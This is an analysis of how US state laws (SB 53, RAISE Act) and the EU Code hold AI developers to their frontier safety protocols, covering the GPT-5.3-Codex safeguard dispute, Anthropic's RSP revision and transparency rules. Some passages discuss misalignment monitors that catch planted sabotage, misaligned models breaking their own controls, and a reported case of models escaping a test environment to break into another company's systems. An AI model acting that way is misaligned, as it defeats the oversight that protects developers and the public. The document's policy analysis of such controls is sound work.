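Missing documents are the easiest violations to prove. The rule covers the protocol, the transparency reports and the summaries of risk from internal use. Because these documents must be "compliant", a protocol that skips one of the ten required topics is a violation on its face. An entry that only repeats the topic's name is arguably a violation too, since it describes no approach.

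To show that a developer broke its own protocol, the state must prove both what the protocol required and what the company did. Protocols mix promises ("we will test") with descriptions of current practice ("we monitor"), and SB 53 does not explain what it means to comply with a description. A company that quietly stops monitoring has arguably broken its protocol even though it never promised to continue. Courts must construe the Act liberally, but that rule applies only to the statute's text, not to the company's protocol. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) also concludes that what counts as a violation is still legally unclear.

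The rule on false statements bars every frontier developer, large or small, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or about how it manages that risk. It also bars a large developer from making such a statement about whether it has implemented or complied with its protocol. It exempts a statement that "was made in good faith and was reasonable under the circumstances". Good faith alone is not enough, so an executive who sincerely believed a claim but never checked it could still be liable.

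This exception covers only statements. Suppose a company promises to test every model before its staff use it widely, and an engineer skips one test. The company's records look complete, so it announces that it followed its protocol. The exception may excuse the announcement, but SB 53 has no similar exception for the missed test. Good faith could at most reduce the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation.

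Vague wording protects a developer against charges of making a false statement and of breaking a promise. If a protocol says "Our safeguards are robust," for example, either charge would be hard to prove.

### The clause that SB 53 left out

California's SB 1047 required each protocol to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for the developer or a third party to "readily ascertain" whether the developer had followed them. Another clause required the developer to ensure that its staff implemented the protocol "as written".

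Under those clauses, a vague promise would itself have been a violation, so the company that wrote the protocol would have carried the risk of unclear drafting. The phrase "sufficient detail" leaves room for argument, but the requirement would have given the state grounds to challenge a protocol before anything had gone wrong.

SB 53, which a committee analysis for the California Assembly called "much narrower than its predecessor", did not keep the clause. Illinois reuses California's wording for the ten topics. New York's requirement for detail only partly restores the clause, because a detailed protocol can still be untestable. A company can spend five pages describing a holistic judgement without giving anyone a way to tell whether it made that judgement properly. The EU's Code of Practice comes close to the clause for one part of the protocol, because it requires risk tiers to be measurable.

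### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

On 5 February 2026, five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Fortune (2026) quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, calling it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity on its internal risk scale. But according to OpenAI's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold. The model was the first to pass all three of OpenAI's cyber benchmarks, so the company could not rule out a High rating and treated the model as High as a precaution.

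OpenAI's protocol, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), determined what followed from that rating. A table in it lists each capability threshold, the associated risk, and the safeguards in separate columns. For High cyber capability, the safeguards column calls for security controls, protection against misuse by customers, work on cyberdefence, and "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". A misaligned model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The worry is that such a model, if skilled at hacking and used throughout the company, could break the controls on itself.

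The risk column of the same row describes that worry with a condition: "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". OpenAI defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a sequence of actions long enough for a serious attack.

The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53. It argued that OpenAI had treated the model as High, that the framework required misalignment safeguards at that level, and that OpenAI did not appear to have them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) quotes the group's founder, Tyler Johnston, calling the potential violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

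OpenAI replied that the extra safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber capability with long-range autonomy, which GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53". OpenAI had already written in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and could give the impression that every High cyber model needed these safeguards. It promised to clarify its intended meaning in future versions.

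Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, answered that the text did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher's article for the Midas Project, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, reports that the writers Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

#### Testing the two readings

The safeguards column supports the Midas Project's reading, because OpenAI stated other limits there but did not mention autonomy. It specified that misuse safeguards are "for external deployment" and misalignment safeguards are "for large-scale internal deployment".

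OpenAI bases its case on the document's structure. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and OpenAI's procedure for choosing safeguards starts by identifying the plausible ways the risk could arise. In the cyber row, misalignment appears only in the risk that depends on autonomy. OpenAI therefore argues that a model without autonomy poses no such risk to guard against.

A separate table weakens this argument a little. It lists long-range autonomy among the abilities that OpenAI is still researching, and its planned response is to require a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with High capability in a tracked area. If autonomy triggers that response, the promise in the cyber row adds little, because the autonomy entry would already cover a highly autonomous hacking model. Courts generally avoid readings that make words redundant. But OpenAI headed the column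 "Potential response", so it may have included the cyber row to turn a possibility into a requirement.

Appendix C.2, which the disputed promise cites, is the best evidence against OpenAI's reading. It lists five claims that OpenAI can use to show that its misalignment safeguards are sufficient, and one of them is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", supported by tests of long-range autonomy. The framework therefore already allowed OpenAI to argue within the safeguards assessment that a model lacks autonomy, using test results as support. On OpenAI's reading, this claim would be useless, because any model that needed the assessment would already have the autonomy that the claim denies.

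OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no robust evaluations of long-range autonomy and had relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, which tests command-line work. The other evidence was mixed. The model solved 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, which OpenAI took to suggest improved long-horizon autonomy, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw it make progress on hard cyber problems over tens of hours. But the model solved none of the challenges in CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage attack scenarios run by the security company Irregular. OpenAI's definition of long-range autonomy is also demanding, since it includes tricking people where an attack requires it. OpenAI's conclusion therefore had some support, but it resolved its doubts in opposite ways, treating the model as High because it could not rule that out and as lacking autonomy because nobody had shown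 otherwise.

OpenAI was monitoring its staff's use of the model only after the fact, and it conceded that such monitoring would not be adequate for a safeguards report on internal deployment. But the appendix would have let the company rely on a different claim, such as that the model's values were sound, so this concession is not quite an admission that it broke its commitment. OpenAI did write that its monitoring suggested a low propensity for misalignment. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, noted that the model's stronger sabotage abilities may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely mainly on inability.

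The Midas Project's reading is the better one, but a penalty case would still have been hard to win. The state would have had to show that SB 53 held OpenAI to the Preparedness Framework, and that the company's internal use was "large-scale", a term the framework does not define. The framework also gives the chief executive, or a designee, all final decisions, "including accepting any residual risks", so OpenAI could have argued that a deployment its leadership approved complied almost by definition. *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices* (2025) compares what such documents permit with what they claim, and concludes that reducing AI risk will take stronger governance than industry self-regulation.

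A charge of false statement would have been even weaker. OpenAI published its interpretation with the model, which is good evidence that it acted in good faith, so its statement of confidence probably falls within the exception even if the interpretation was wrong. Under SB 1047's clause, the admission of ambiguity would have hurt the company badly, because a third party could hardly "readily ascertain" whether OpenAI had followed the wording if OpenAI itself found it unclear.

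#### What happened afterwards

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation.

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, saying that the Preparedness Framework was still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI states in the new framework that it is the company's protocol under SB 53. The new framework promises "appropriate safety mitigations" but has no counterpart to the disputed safeguard, so the promise that OpenAI had said it would clarify is missing from the text that now binds it in California.

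The argument returned in July, after OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Johnston argued that these models clearly had long-range autonomy, since they had reportedly worked on their own for days, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI's reading of the disputed row would have required safeguards for models with long-range autonomy.

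Johnston pointed to another unclear phrase in the Preparedness Framework's definition of its "Critical" level, at which OpenAI promises to halt further development. The level covers a model that can develop zero-day exploits (attacks on flaws that nobody has yet found and fixed) "of all severity levels". That might mean the model must have exploited the gravest flaws, such as those that give an attacker control of a computer's operating system, but the framework gives no scale of severity and no number of exploits. OpenAI copied the phrase into the highest cyber tier of the new document, so its legal protocol now contains the same uncertainty.

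### What courts do with "reasonable"

An American appeals court has considered how a judge would enforce a vague safety duty. An employee of LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory in Georgia, installed file-sharing software on a work computer and exposed a file with personal details of about 9,300 people. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, ruled that the company's weak data security was an unfair practice. It ordered LabMD to run a security programme "reasonably designed" to protect personal information.

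In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit struck down the FTC's order requiring LabMD to set up a new security programme. The court assumed, for the sake of argument, that the FTC was right about LabMD's past conduct. It objected that the order did not require the company to stop any specific act and gave no standard for judging the new programme. The judges imagined a later hearing at which the FTC accused LabMD of disobeying the order. The FTC's expert would testify that a reasonable programme needs some particular measure, LabMD's expert would disagree, and nothing in the order would help the judge choose between them. The judge would end up managing the company's security. The FTC has since written more specific orders, which name safeguards such as encryption and access controls.

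Only part of this carries over to SB 53. Courts demand precision in an order because a company that disobeys one can face penalties or contempt proceedings without a new trial on whether its conduct was unlawful. Legislatures have more freedom to use general terms. Negligence law has long relied on "reasonable care", and judges have given the phrase content case by case. An AI developer also writes its own protocol, so it would struggle to argue that it had no notice of the terms. The Eleventh Circuit's rulings also do not bind courts in California, because the circuit covers only Alabama, Florida and Georgia.

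A judge who must decide whether a developer's safeguards were "appropriate" will face the same problem of proof, with opposing experts testifying for each side. The precedent would matter most if a court ordered a developer to follow its protocol in future, because any vague wording in the protocol would become part of the order.

### How specific are the protocols now?

In December 2025, Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the risk-management organisation SaferAI, scored the protocols of 12 companies against 65 weighted criteria, which they adapted from practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each of the 780 scores came with a quotation from the protocol, the reasons for the score and a suggested improvement.

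Of the 12 companies, Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that copied the best practice among the 12 on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Much of the weakness is therefore a matter of choice, because companies had already written down better promises than most of their competitors were making.

| What the criteria cover | Median score | Score from copying the best of the 12 |
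|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

The widest gap is in governance, where companies can borrow practices from other industries without waiting for advances in AI research. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words such as "severe" without a measurable definition. Many protocols used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as pausing development. The researchers concluded that the documents work better as internal tools than as a way to hold companies accountable.

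These scores rate documents, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that a written commitment may not reflect what a company does. The scores also don't measure legal compliance. A company that scores 8% may fully comply with SB 53, and it has made fewer commitments that it could breach than a company that scores 34%. According to Gallagher, the International AI Safety Report, a broader assessment published in 2026, found that the effectiveness of the protocols remained uncertain and that outside assessments of compliance were still limited.

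### The parts of a checkable promise

An outsider can check a promise only if it specifies what triggers it, what the company will then do, who is responsible, the deadline, what record will be kept, and which exceptions apply. Companies have had problems with most of these.

Google's protocol promises new evaluations when an update brings "a material increase in performance". In February 2026, as Gallagher describes, Google updated Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini model for hard problems. The updated mode scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, and later that the company had carried out additional ones. A more precise trigger would have helped, but the lack of a dated, published result was the more serious gap, because nobody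 outside Google could tell what it had tested before the launch.

In August 2025, Elon Musk's company xAI adopted a protocol that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a public test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The exception may be sensible, but Gallagher's account suggests that xAI announced it only after the fact. Anyone could see the conflict because xAI had committed itself to a number on a named test.

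The sentence at the centre of the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a useful one to rewrite because it lacks almost all the details needed to enforce it. OpenAI wrote that High cyber capability requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment (Appendix C.2) for large-scale internal deployment". The appendix gives only "illustrative" examples, so even what OpenAI must do is unclear. The numbers in the rewritten version below are invented.

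The trigger comes first, since without one nobody knows when the duty begins:

> If the Safety Advisory Group rates a model High for cybersecurity, or cannot rule that rating out, the company must have a misalignment monitor in place before more than 100 employees can use the model.

This replaces "large-scale" with a number and settles whether a precautionary rating counts. One hundred is arbitrary, but so would any other number be, and an arbitrary number is easier to enforce than an adjective. The promise now needs to explain what the monitor does and how well it must work:

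> The monitor must review every command the model issues on company systems before the command runs, and hold any command it flags until an employee approves it. In a test, the monitor must catch at least 95 of 100 acts of sabotage planted by staff who did not build it.

The number of planted acts matters as much as the percentage. If the company had promised only "95%", it could have run 20 trials and passed with 19. A monitor that really catches just 85% of sabotage would pass that short test with a probability of:

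0.85²⁰ + 20 × 0.15 × 0.85¹⁹ ≈ 0.18

With 100 trials and a pass mark of 95, the same monitor has less than a 0.2% chance. The next addition puts a person and a deadline on the promise:

> The chief information security officer must certify the test result before more than 100 employees get access. If a model receives its High rating when more than 100 employees already have access, the company must reduce that number to 100 or fewer within 48 hours and keep it there until the officer has certified the monitor.

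An outsider still has nothing to look at, so the company adds a record:

> The company must keep the test results and access logs for five years. It must publish the certificate, with its date and the monitor's score, within 30 days of signature.

Finally, the company deals with autonomy, the subject of the original dispute:

> The only exception is for a model that scores below the pass mark on every long-range autonomy test listed in this protocol. If the protocol lists no such test, the exception does not apply.

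If this version had been in force in February 2026, the argument would have been short. OpenAI's monitoring would have failed the requirement because it reviewed actions after they had happened. The company would have had trouble using the exception because it had no robust test of autonomy to list. Anyone could have looked for the certificate. Only an auditor or a regulator with the access logs could have checked the number of employees, but it would have been clear exactly what to count.

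OpenAI could also have written its own interpretation into the exception by naming TerminalBench and a score below which no misalignment safeguards were necessary. That promise would have been weaker but just as easy to check. Specific wording lets the public see how strict a protocol is, even though it doesn't make the protocol strict.

### The case against precise thresholds

The numbers in the rewritten promise may be wrong, and the planted sabotage includes only tricks that the testers thought of. If researchers invent something better than a monitor, the company must keep running the monitor, change its protocol or break the law. OpenAI's cyber tests changed so quickly that a protocol permanently fixing the April 2025 versions would soon have required the company to measure the wrong thing. According to OpenAI, it introduced its simulated network attacks that April, rebuilt its set of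 hacking puzzles in July, removing some tasks as trivial, and added new network scenarios with three later releases. It also considers a pass on all three of its current benchmarks necessary but not sufficient for a High rating.

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has similarly defended SB 53 for not prescribing specific standards. As Gallagher summarises his argument, the technology is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best standards, and technologists should lead. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Singer and colleagues (2026) warn that acting too early could entrench ineffective policies, but that delay could leave society exposed to serious risks. They say that California must still decide, among other things, how detailed protocols should be as it implements the law.

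Sharp thresholds also put pressure on the people who do the measuring. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original protocol, said that its binding commitments had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls as a result. At xAI, a later model scored 49% on the honesty test, one point under the 50% limit. That may be a coincidence, but a company has less reason to keep improving a model once its score is under the limit.

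These are good reasons to be careful with numbers on technical tests, but they don't justify leaving out the rest of a promise. An officer's title, a deadline, a duty to keep records and a list of exceptions do not go out of date when models improve. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute was about whether a condition in one column of a table also applied to the next, not about an outdated threshold. OpenAI could have settled that question by adding one sentence before it released the model.

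When nobody yet knows the right pass mark for a test, a developer can promise a procedure for choosing it. For example, it might commit to publishing the pass mark before each test begins and the score afterwards. The pass mark could then change with every model, but the developer could not choose it after seeing the result.

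## Can a developer weaken its protocol and still comply?

In most cases, a developer can weaken its protocol and still comply. In California, a large developer may do so at any time, as long as the new text still covers the ten topics required by *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that creates the duty to have a protocol. The developer must review the protocol at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified protocol and a justification within 30 days.

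A change can therefore take effect before anyone outside the company knows about it. A developer could adopt a weaker protocol on 1 March, release a model under it on 2 March and publish the new text on 31 March. It would have trouble hiding the change for that long, because by the time it releases the model it must publish a transparency report summarising the steps it took to fulfil the protocol. A report that described the new steps as if nothing had changed might well be misleading. An amendment presumably can't excuse an earlier breach, so deleting a promised test from the protocol in March should not help a company that skipped the test in February.

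SB 53 does not define "material modification" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer first decides whether a change is material. An edit Anthropic made to its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025 shows how much discretion this leaves. The policy's security standard already excluded attacks by highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a foreign state. In the same month that Anthropic first put the standard into effect, it extended this exclusion to sophisticated insiders in general. Anthropic (2026) lists this as a "minor revision". SB 53 was still a bill at the time, but a company that made a similar edit to its legal protocol today could call it immaterial and offer no justification. That would be a poor reading of the law, which specifically requires protocols to cover insider theft of unreleased weights.

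New York has the same annual review and 30-day rule, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) summarises the Illinois duty as one to "annually update" the protocol, which may be shorthand for a review like California's.

The EU's Code of Practice is stricter about changes. A signatory must assess its protocol at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the protocol has become inadequate or that it is not following the protocol. Each update needs a version number, a date and a changelog explaining what changed and why. The signatory must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming the update. The protocol must also remain at least state of the art, so weakening it could breach the Code.

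No California authority can refuse a change, because SB 53 has no approval step. The law also does not require the justification for a change to be a good one, so a developer could probably just say that its competitors do less. New York and Illinois appear not to have added an approval step. The AI Office cannot veto an update in advance either, but the Commission has stronger powers afterwards. It can require a provider to comply if the provider no longer meets its duties under the AI Act, and where the risk is serious it can demand further safeguards or have the model restricted or recalled.

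### The incentive to promise less

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished a round of evaluations three days after its own three-month deadline. It then lengthened the interval to six months, saying it wanted to avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. Both the disclosure and the change look reasonable. But if that deadline had been in a protocol under SB 53, Anthropic would have been admitting a violation, although presumably one that deserved a small penalty. A competitor that had promised to evaluate its models "regularly", and had not done so for five months, would have had no violation to disclose.

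Any law that makes companies keep their own promises gives them a reason to promise less. A precise and ambitious promise adds legal risk and brings no legal benefit, so a careful lawyer will prefer a text that commits the company to somewhat less than it already does. For example, the disputed safeguard in the GPT-5.3-Codex case has no counterpart in the document that OpenAI later named as its protocol under SB 53.

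The freedom to amend a protocol makes it less risky for a company to make an ambitious promise, because if the company finds it can't keep the promise, it can withdraw it before breaking it. But this freedom also makes the promise less valuable to everyone else.

### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 matched each capability threshold with a set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the company could not build the safeguards in time, it committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment.

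The new policy separates what Anthropic will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic still promises to maintain its ASL-3 protections against chemical and biological weapons, which include filters on users' questions and the model's answers. Security strong enough to stop a hostile state from stealing model weights is now a recommendation for the industry. The policy also introduces Risk Reports, due every three to six months, in which Anthropic must set out the overall danger from its models and explain why the benefits justify it. A new Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals against which Anthropic will publicly grade itself, but which are "not hard commitments".

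Anthropic's main reason was competition. It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

Anthropic (2026) also said that its thresholds were much less clear than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial did not settle the question. By the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Few governments or competitors would have followed a pause based on such evidence.

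In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Karnofsky wrote in a personal capacity that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect the weights against state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's work so much that the effect would be similar. That prospect was why he had felt pressure to find that models lacked dangerous abilities.

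#### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argued that it did, and that people had relied on the promise. He quoted Oliver Habryka, a critic of the company, who said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a commitment the company could not back out of. Mowshowitz still thought it better for Anthropic to withdraw the commitment openly than to break it quietly later. On the day Anthropic released version 3, Karnofsky had pointed out that the policy always allowed revisions, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pause unilaterally under some conditions.

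Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (2026), reacted negatively at first but became more favourable as they studied the details. They agreed that the competitive problem was real and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard. They still thought the change made the company more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also pointed out that Anthropic could have made more promises that did not depend on its competitors, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability.

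That last criticism is the strongest because the argument from competition doesn't apply to it. Requiring the board to approve a release puts a company at little disadvantage, even if every other company is reckless. Anthropic adopted a version of this rule, but it applies only when the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk other developers already create.

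### Which document does the law bind?

Two months before it dropped the pause, Anthropic had published a separate protocol, the Frontier Compliance Framework. Anthropic said this would serve as its compliance document for SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. The table compares the two as Anthropic describes them.

| | Frontier Compliance Framework | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3 |
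|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Comply with SB 53 and other regulations | Set out the company's voluntary policy and its advice to the industry |
| Risks covered | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; sabotage and loss of control; harmful manipulation | Chemical and biological weapons; high-stakes sabotage; automated research |
| Main contents | Tiers of capability, approach to safeguards, protection of weights, response to incidents | Company plans, industry recommendations, Risk Reports, Roadmap, internal governance |
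| Changing it | Publish a material change and a justification within 30 days | Board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust; publish by the date the change takes effect |
| Penalty for not following it | Up to $1 million per violation in California | None under the duty to follow a protocol |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body separate from Anthropic's board, oversees parts of the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic must also publish changes to the policy no later than the day they take effect, so the policy has a stricter amendment procedure than the document the law governs.

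A court would probably hold Anthropic only to its Frontier Compliance Framework, although the Attorney General could try to argue that the Responsible Scaling Policy is legally binding too. The text published by the New York State Senate defines a frontier AI framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and California's definition is the same. The Responsible Scaling Policy seems to fit this definition, which doesn't depend on what the company calls the document. But the duty to comply applies to a protocol that covers all ten topics, and Anthropic wrote the Frontier Compliance Framework for that purpose. The policy also states that it uses "catastrophic risk" in its ordinary meaning and leaves SB 53's definition to separate documents.

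If so, the 30-day rule did not apply when Anthropic withdrew its best-known safety commitment, less than two months after SB 53 took effect. In December, Anthropic had praised the law for ensuring that such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". Anthropic published the change and explained it at length, but SB 53 probably did not require it to do so.

A company can legitimately keep a voluntary policy separate from its binding protocol, because it can be more ambitious and candid where missing a goal does not lead to a penalty. But readers may mistake the voluntary policy for the binding protocol.

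### What holds a developer back

The required contents limit what a developer can leave out. According to Williams and Freund, version 3 of Anthropic's voluntary policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. The Frontier Compliance Framework includes all of these, presumably because they fall under SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. So the law can make a developer address a subject that its voluntary policy has dropped, but the developer may still weaken every threshold and safeguard as long as the protocol covers all ten topics.

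Public reaction has more influence on the strength of the promises, though not always in the right direction. Karnofsky began pushing for the new policy in February 2025 and needed a year to get it through, so in practice Anthropic could not revise its commitments casually. After critics found unclear passages in version 3, Anthropic tightened its definition of the threshold for automated research and stated that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, but it did not restore the commitment to pause.

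Critics are much more likely to notice when a company breaks a promise than when it never makes one. Karnofsky wrote that he would have pushed for a "far less ambitious" first policy if he had expected people to treat later revisions as dishonourable. He was describing only the harm to a company's reputation, and a developer that also faces penalties has even more reason to make modest commitments in its first protocol.

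The false-statement rule covers anything a developer publishes about how it manages catastrophic risk, whether in the legal protocol or in a voluntary document. If Anthropic wrote in a Risk Report that its ASL-3 protections were in place when it knew they were not, it could be liable even though the Responsible Scaling Policy is voluntary. The rule also applies to the justification for an amendment. A company that weakened a safeguard to save money but published a scientific justification would be taking a serious risk, although the state would need internal records to prove the real motive. A company does not break the rule by changing its mind about a promise it made sincerely, or by publishing a weak protocol that is accurate.

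New York's power to make regulations could restrain developers more than any of these. Davis Wright Tremaine says the state's Department of Financial Services has broad rulemaking and enforcement authority. A regulation could define "material modification", require a comparison of the old and new texts, or perhaps require notice before a change takes effect. Since a developer will probably want one protocol for every state, such a rule would also affect California. California has no equivalent, because the final version of SB 53 dropped a proposal to let the Attorney General update its definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

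A New York rule requiring approval for each change would have a weaker legal basis, since the statute only requires developers to publish and justify changes. It might also attract a federal challenge. President Trump has ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider obstacles to a "minimally burdensome" national standard, and Davis Wright Tremaine expects the New York and California laws could be prime targets.

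### Clauses that depend on competitors

A developer may not need to amend its protocol if the text already allows it to relax its safeguards. METR proposed such clauses when it introduced the idea of these policies in 2023. Under METR's proposal, a developer that had exhausted other ways to stop dangerous competitors might continue scaling, but it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its work was no longer safe.

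Anthropic's first policy let it loosen its safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, was much broader. Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and so created a serious risk to the world, because Anthropic's models would then add little to the danger. It would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a highly capable system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

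Version 3 of Anthropic's policy starts from the other end. The company makes modest promises and undertakes to do more in certain situations:

- If it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed until it at least matches their protection.
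- If a competitor adopts a significantly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

A model is "highly capable" here if it can compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. So the first two promises do not apply to weaker models, and in a close race the first may never apply. Karnofsky expected little benefit or harm from these commitments, because a company rarely knows much about its competitors' safeguards.

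#### Would using such a clause break the law?

A developer that weakens its safeguards under a clause in its legal protocol does not breach SB 53 if the clause's conditions are met, because it is still following the protocol. The state could still dispute whether the conditions were met. For example, if the clause requires a competitor to have released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, a developer that relied on a rumour about a model still in training would have broken its protocol. But a claim under Anthropic's second policy, which covered a competitor "about to pass" a threshold, would be very hard to disprove, since another company would hold the evidence.

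The clause provides no defence if it is only in a voluntary policy. A developer whose legal protocol promised a safeguard without exceptions would breach SB 53 by removing that safeguard, however reckless its competitors were. It could avoid the breach by amending the protocol first, which it can do in a day if its own procedures allow. In either case, its next transparency report would have to summarise what it had done to fulfil the protocol.

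One developer's use of such a clause can also allow another to use its own. Suppose three developers have strong, moderate and weak safeguards. The second lowers its safeguards to just above the third's, and the first then lowers its own to just above the second's. Both have kept their promise to remain more protective than the competitor they were responding to, but their safeguards are now close to the weakest of the three. The state laws may not require the third developer to have a protocol at all, if it operates only abroad or has no more than $500 million in revenue.

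The bans on unreasonable risk in SB 1047 and the first version of the RAISE Act would have limited how far a developer could weaken its protocol. A developer could have argued that its model's risk was reasonable given what was already available, but a court would have decided. In Europe, a signatory would have to justify to the AI Office why a risk that previously failed its acceptance criteria is acceptable now that another company is taking it too.

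## What must be public, and what may be withheld?

A large developer in the three states must publish a protocol covering all its frontier models. It must also publish a transparency report for each new or substantially modified model, no later than the day it makes the model available to outsiders. Readers can compare the two documents to check whether the company did what its protocol promised for that model. How much they can check depends mostly on the transparency report, which can be very short.

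### What a transparency report must contain

California's SB 53 requires every frontier developer's report to give seven basic facts: the developer's website, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions on use. Almost none of this bears on catastrophic risk. A large developer must also summarize the catastrophic risk assessments it made under its protocol, their results, how much third-party evaluators were involved, and any other steps it took to fulfil the protocol for that model. It may put all of this in a system card, the technical document that companies already usually publish with a new model.

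SB 53 does not require the summaries to include test methods, the number of attempts or scores. A company could perhaps satisfy the first two required summaries by writing that it had tested the model for biological and cyber risks and that the model stayed below its thresholds. Earlier amendments to the bill, described by the California Assembly's privacy committee, would have required developers to disclose when a model exceeded a capability threshold and to document what they did about it. The final text omits this requirement, but a summary of results that left out a crossed threshold would probably break the rule against misleading statements.

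The item on outside evaluators also requires little disclosure. The word "extent" ought to distinguish a firm that had the model for two days from one that had it for two months. But the developer need not name the firm or publish its findings, and it can comply by reporting that no outsider was involved.

Illinois also requires a large developer to provide its summaries in a machine-readable format, "to facilitate verification of model claims". This will help researchers collect results from many companies, but not compare them if every company uses its own tests. A rule that starts in 2028 will probably be more useful, because it will give the public a regular account of compliance that the developer did not write. Within 30 days of receiving its yearly audit report, a large developer must publish the report, with redactions, and a summary of the findings.

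Only deployment triggers the transparency report, so a developer does not have to publish one for a model that it keeps for its own staff. The public sees only the protocol's general description of internal use, and may not know that the model exists.

### Redactions and omissions

All three states allow a developer to redact these documents where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law. The developer must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction as far as it can without revealing what it is protecting, so just labelling a redaction "confidential" would not be enough. For example, a company might explain that it has removed the pass mark for a test of whether its model can help someone make nerve agents, because the figure would show an attacker which steps the model performs well.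 Readers would still know that a pass mark exists.

None of the three laws sets up a routine review of redactions, so the developer is the first and often the only judge of which ones are necessary. Protecting trade secrets is the reason for redaction most open to abuse, since almost any detail of how a company tests its models could help a competitor.

However, a developer can withhold information more easily by leaving it out of the document in the first place. The duty to explain applies only to material that the company wrote and then removed. If the protocol never contained a pass mark, or the transparency report summarises 40 tests in two sentences, the company has no redaction to justify. A company that publishes a vague protocol in full can therefore look more open than one that writes a detailed protocol, redacts a tenth of it and has to justify each redaction.

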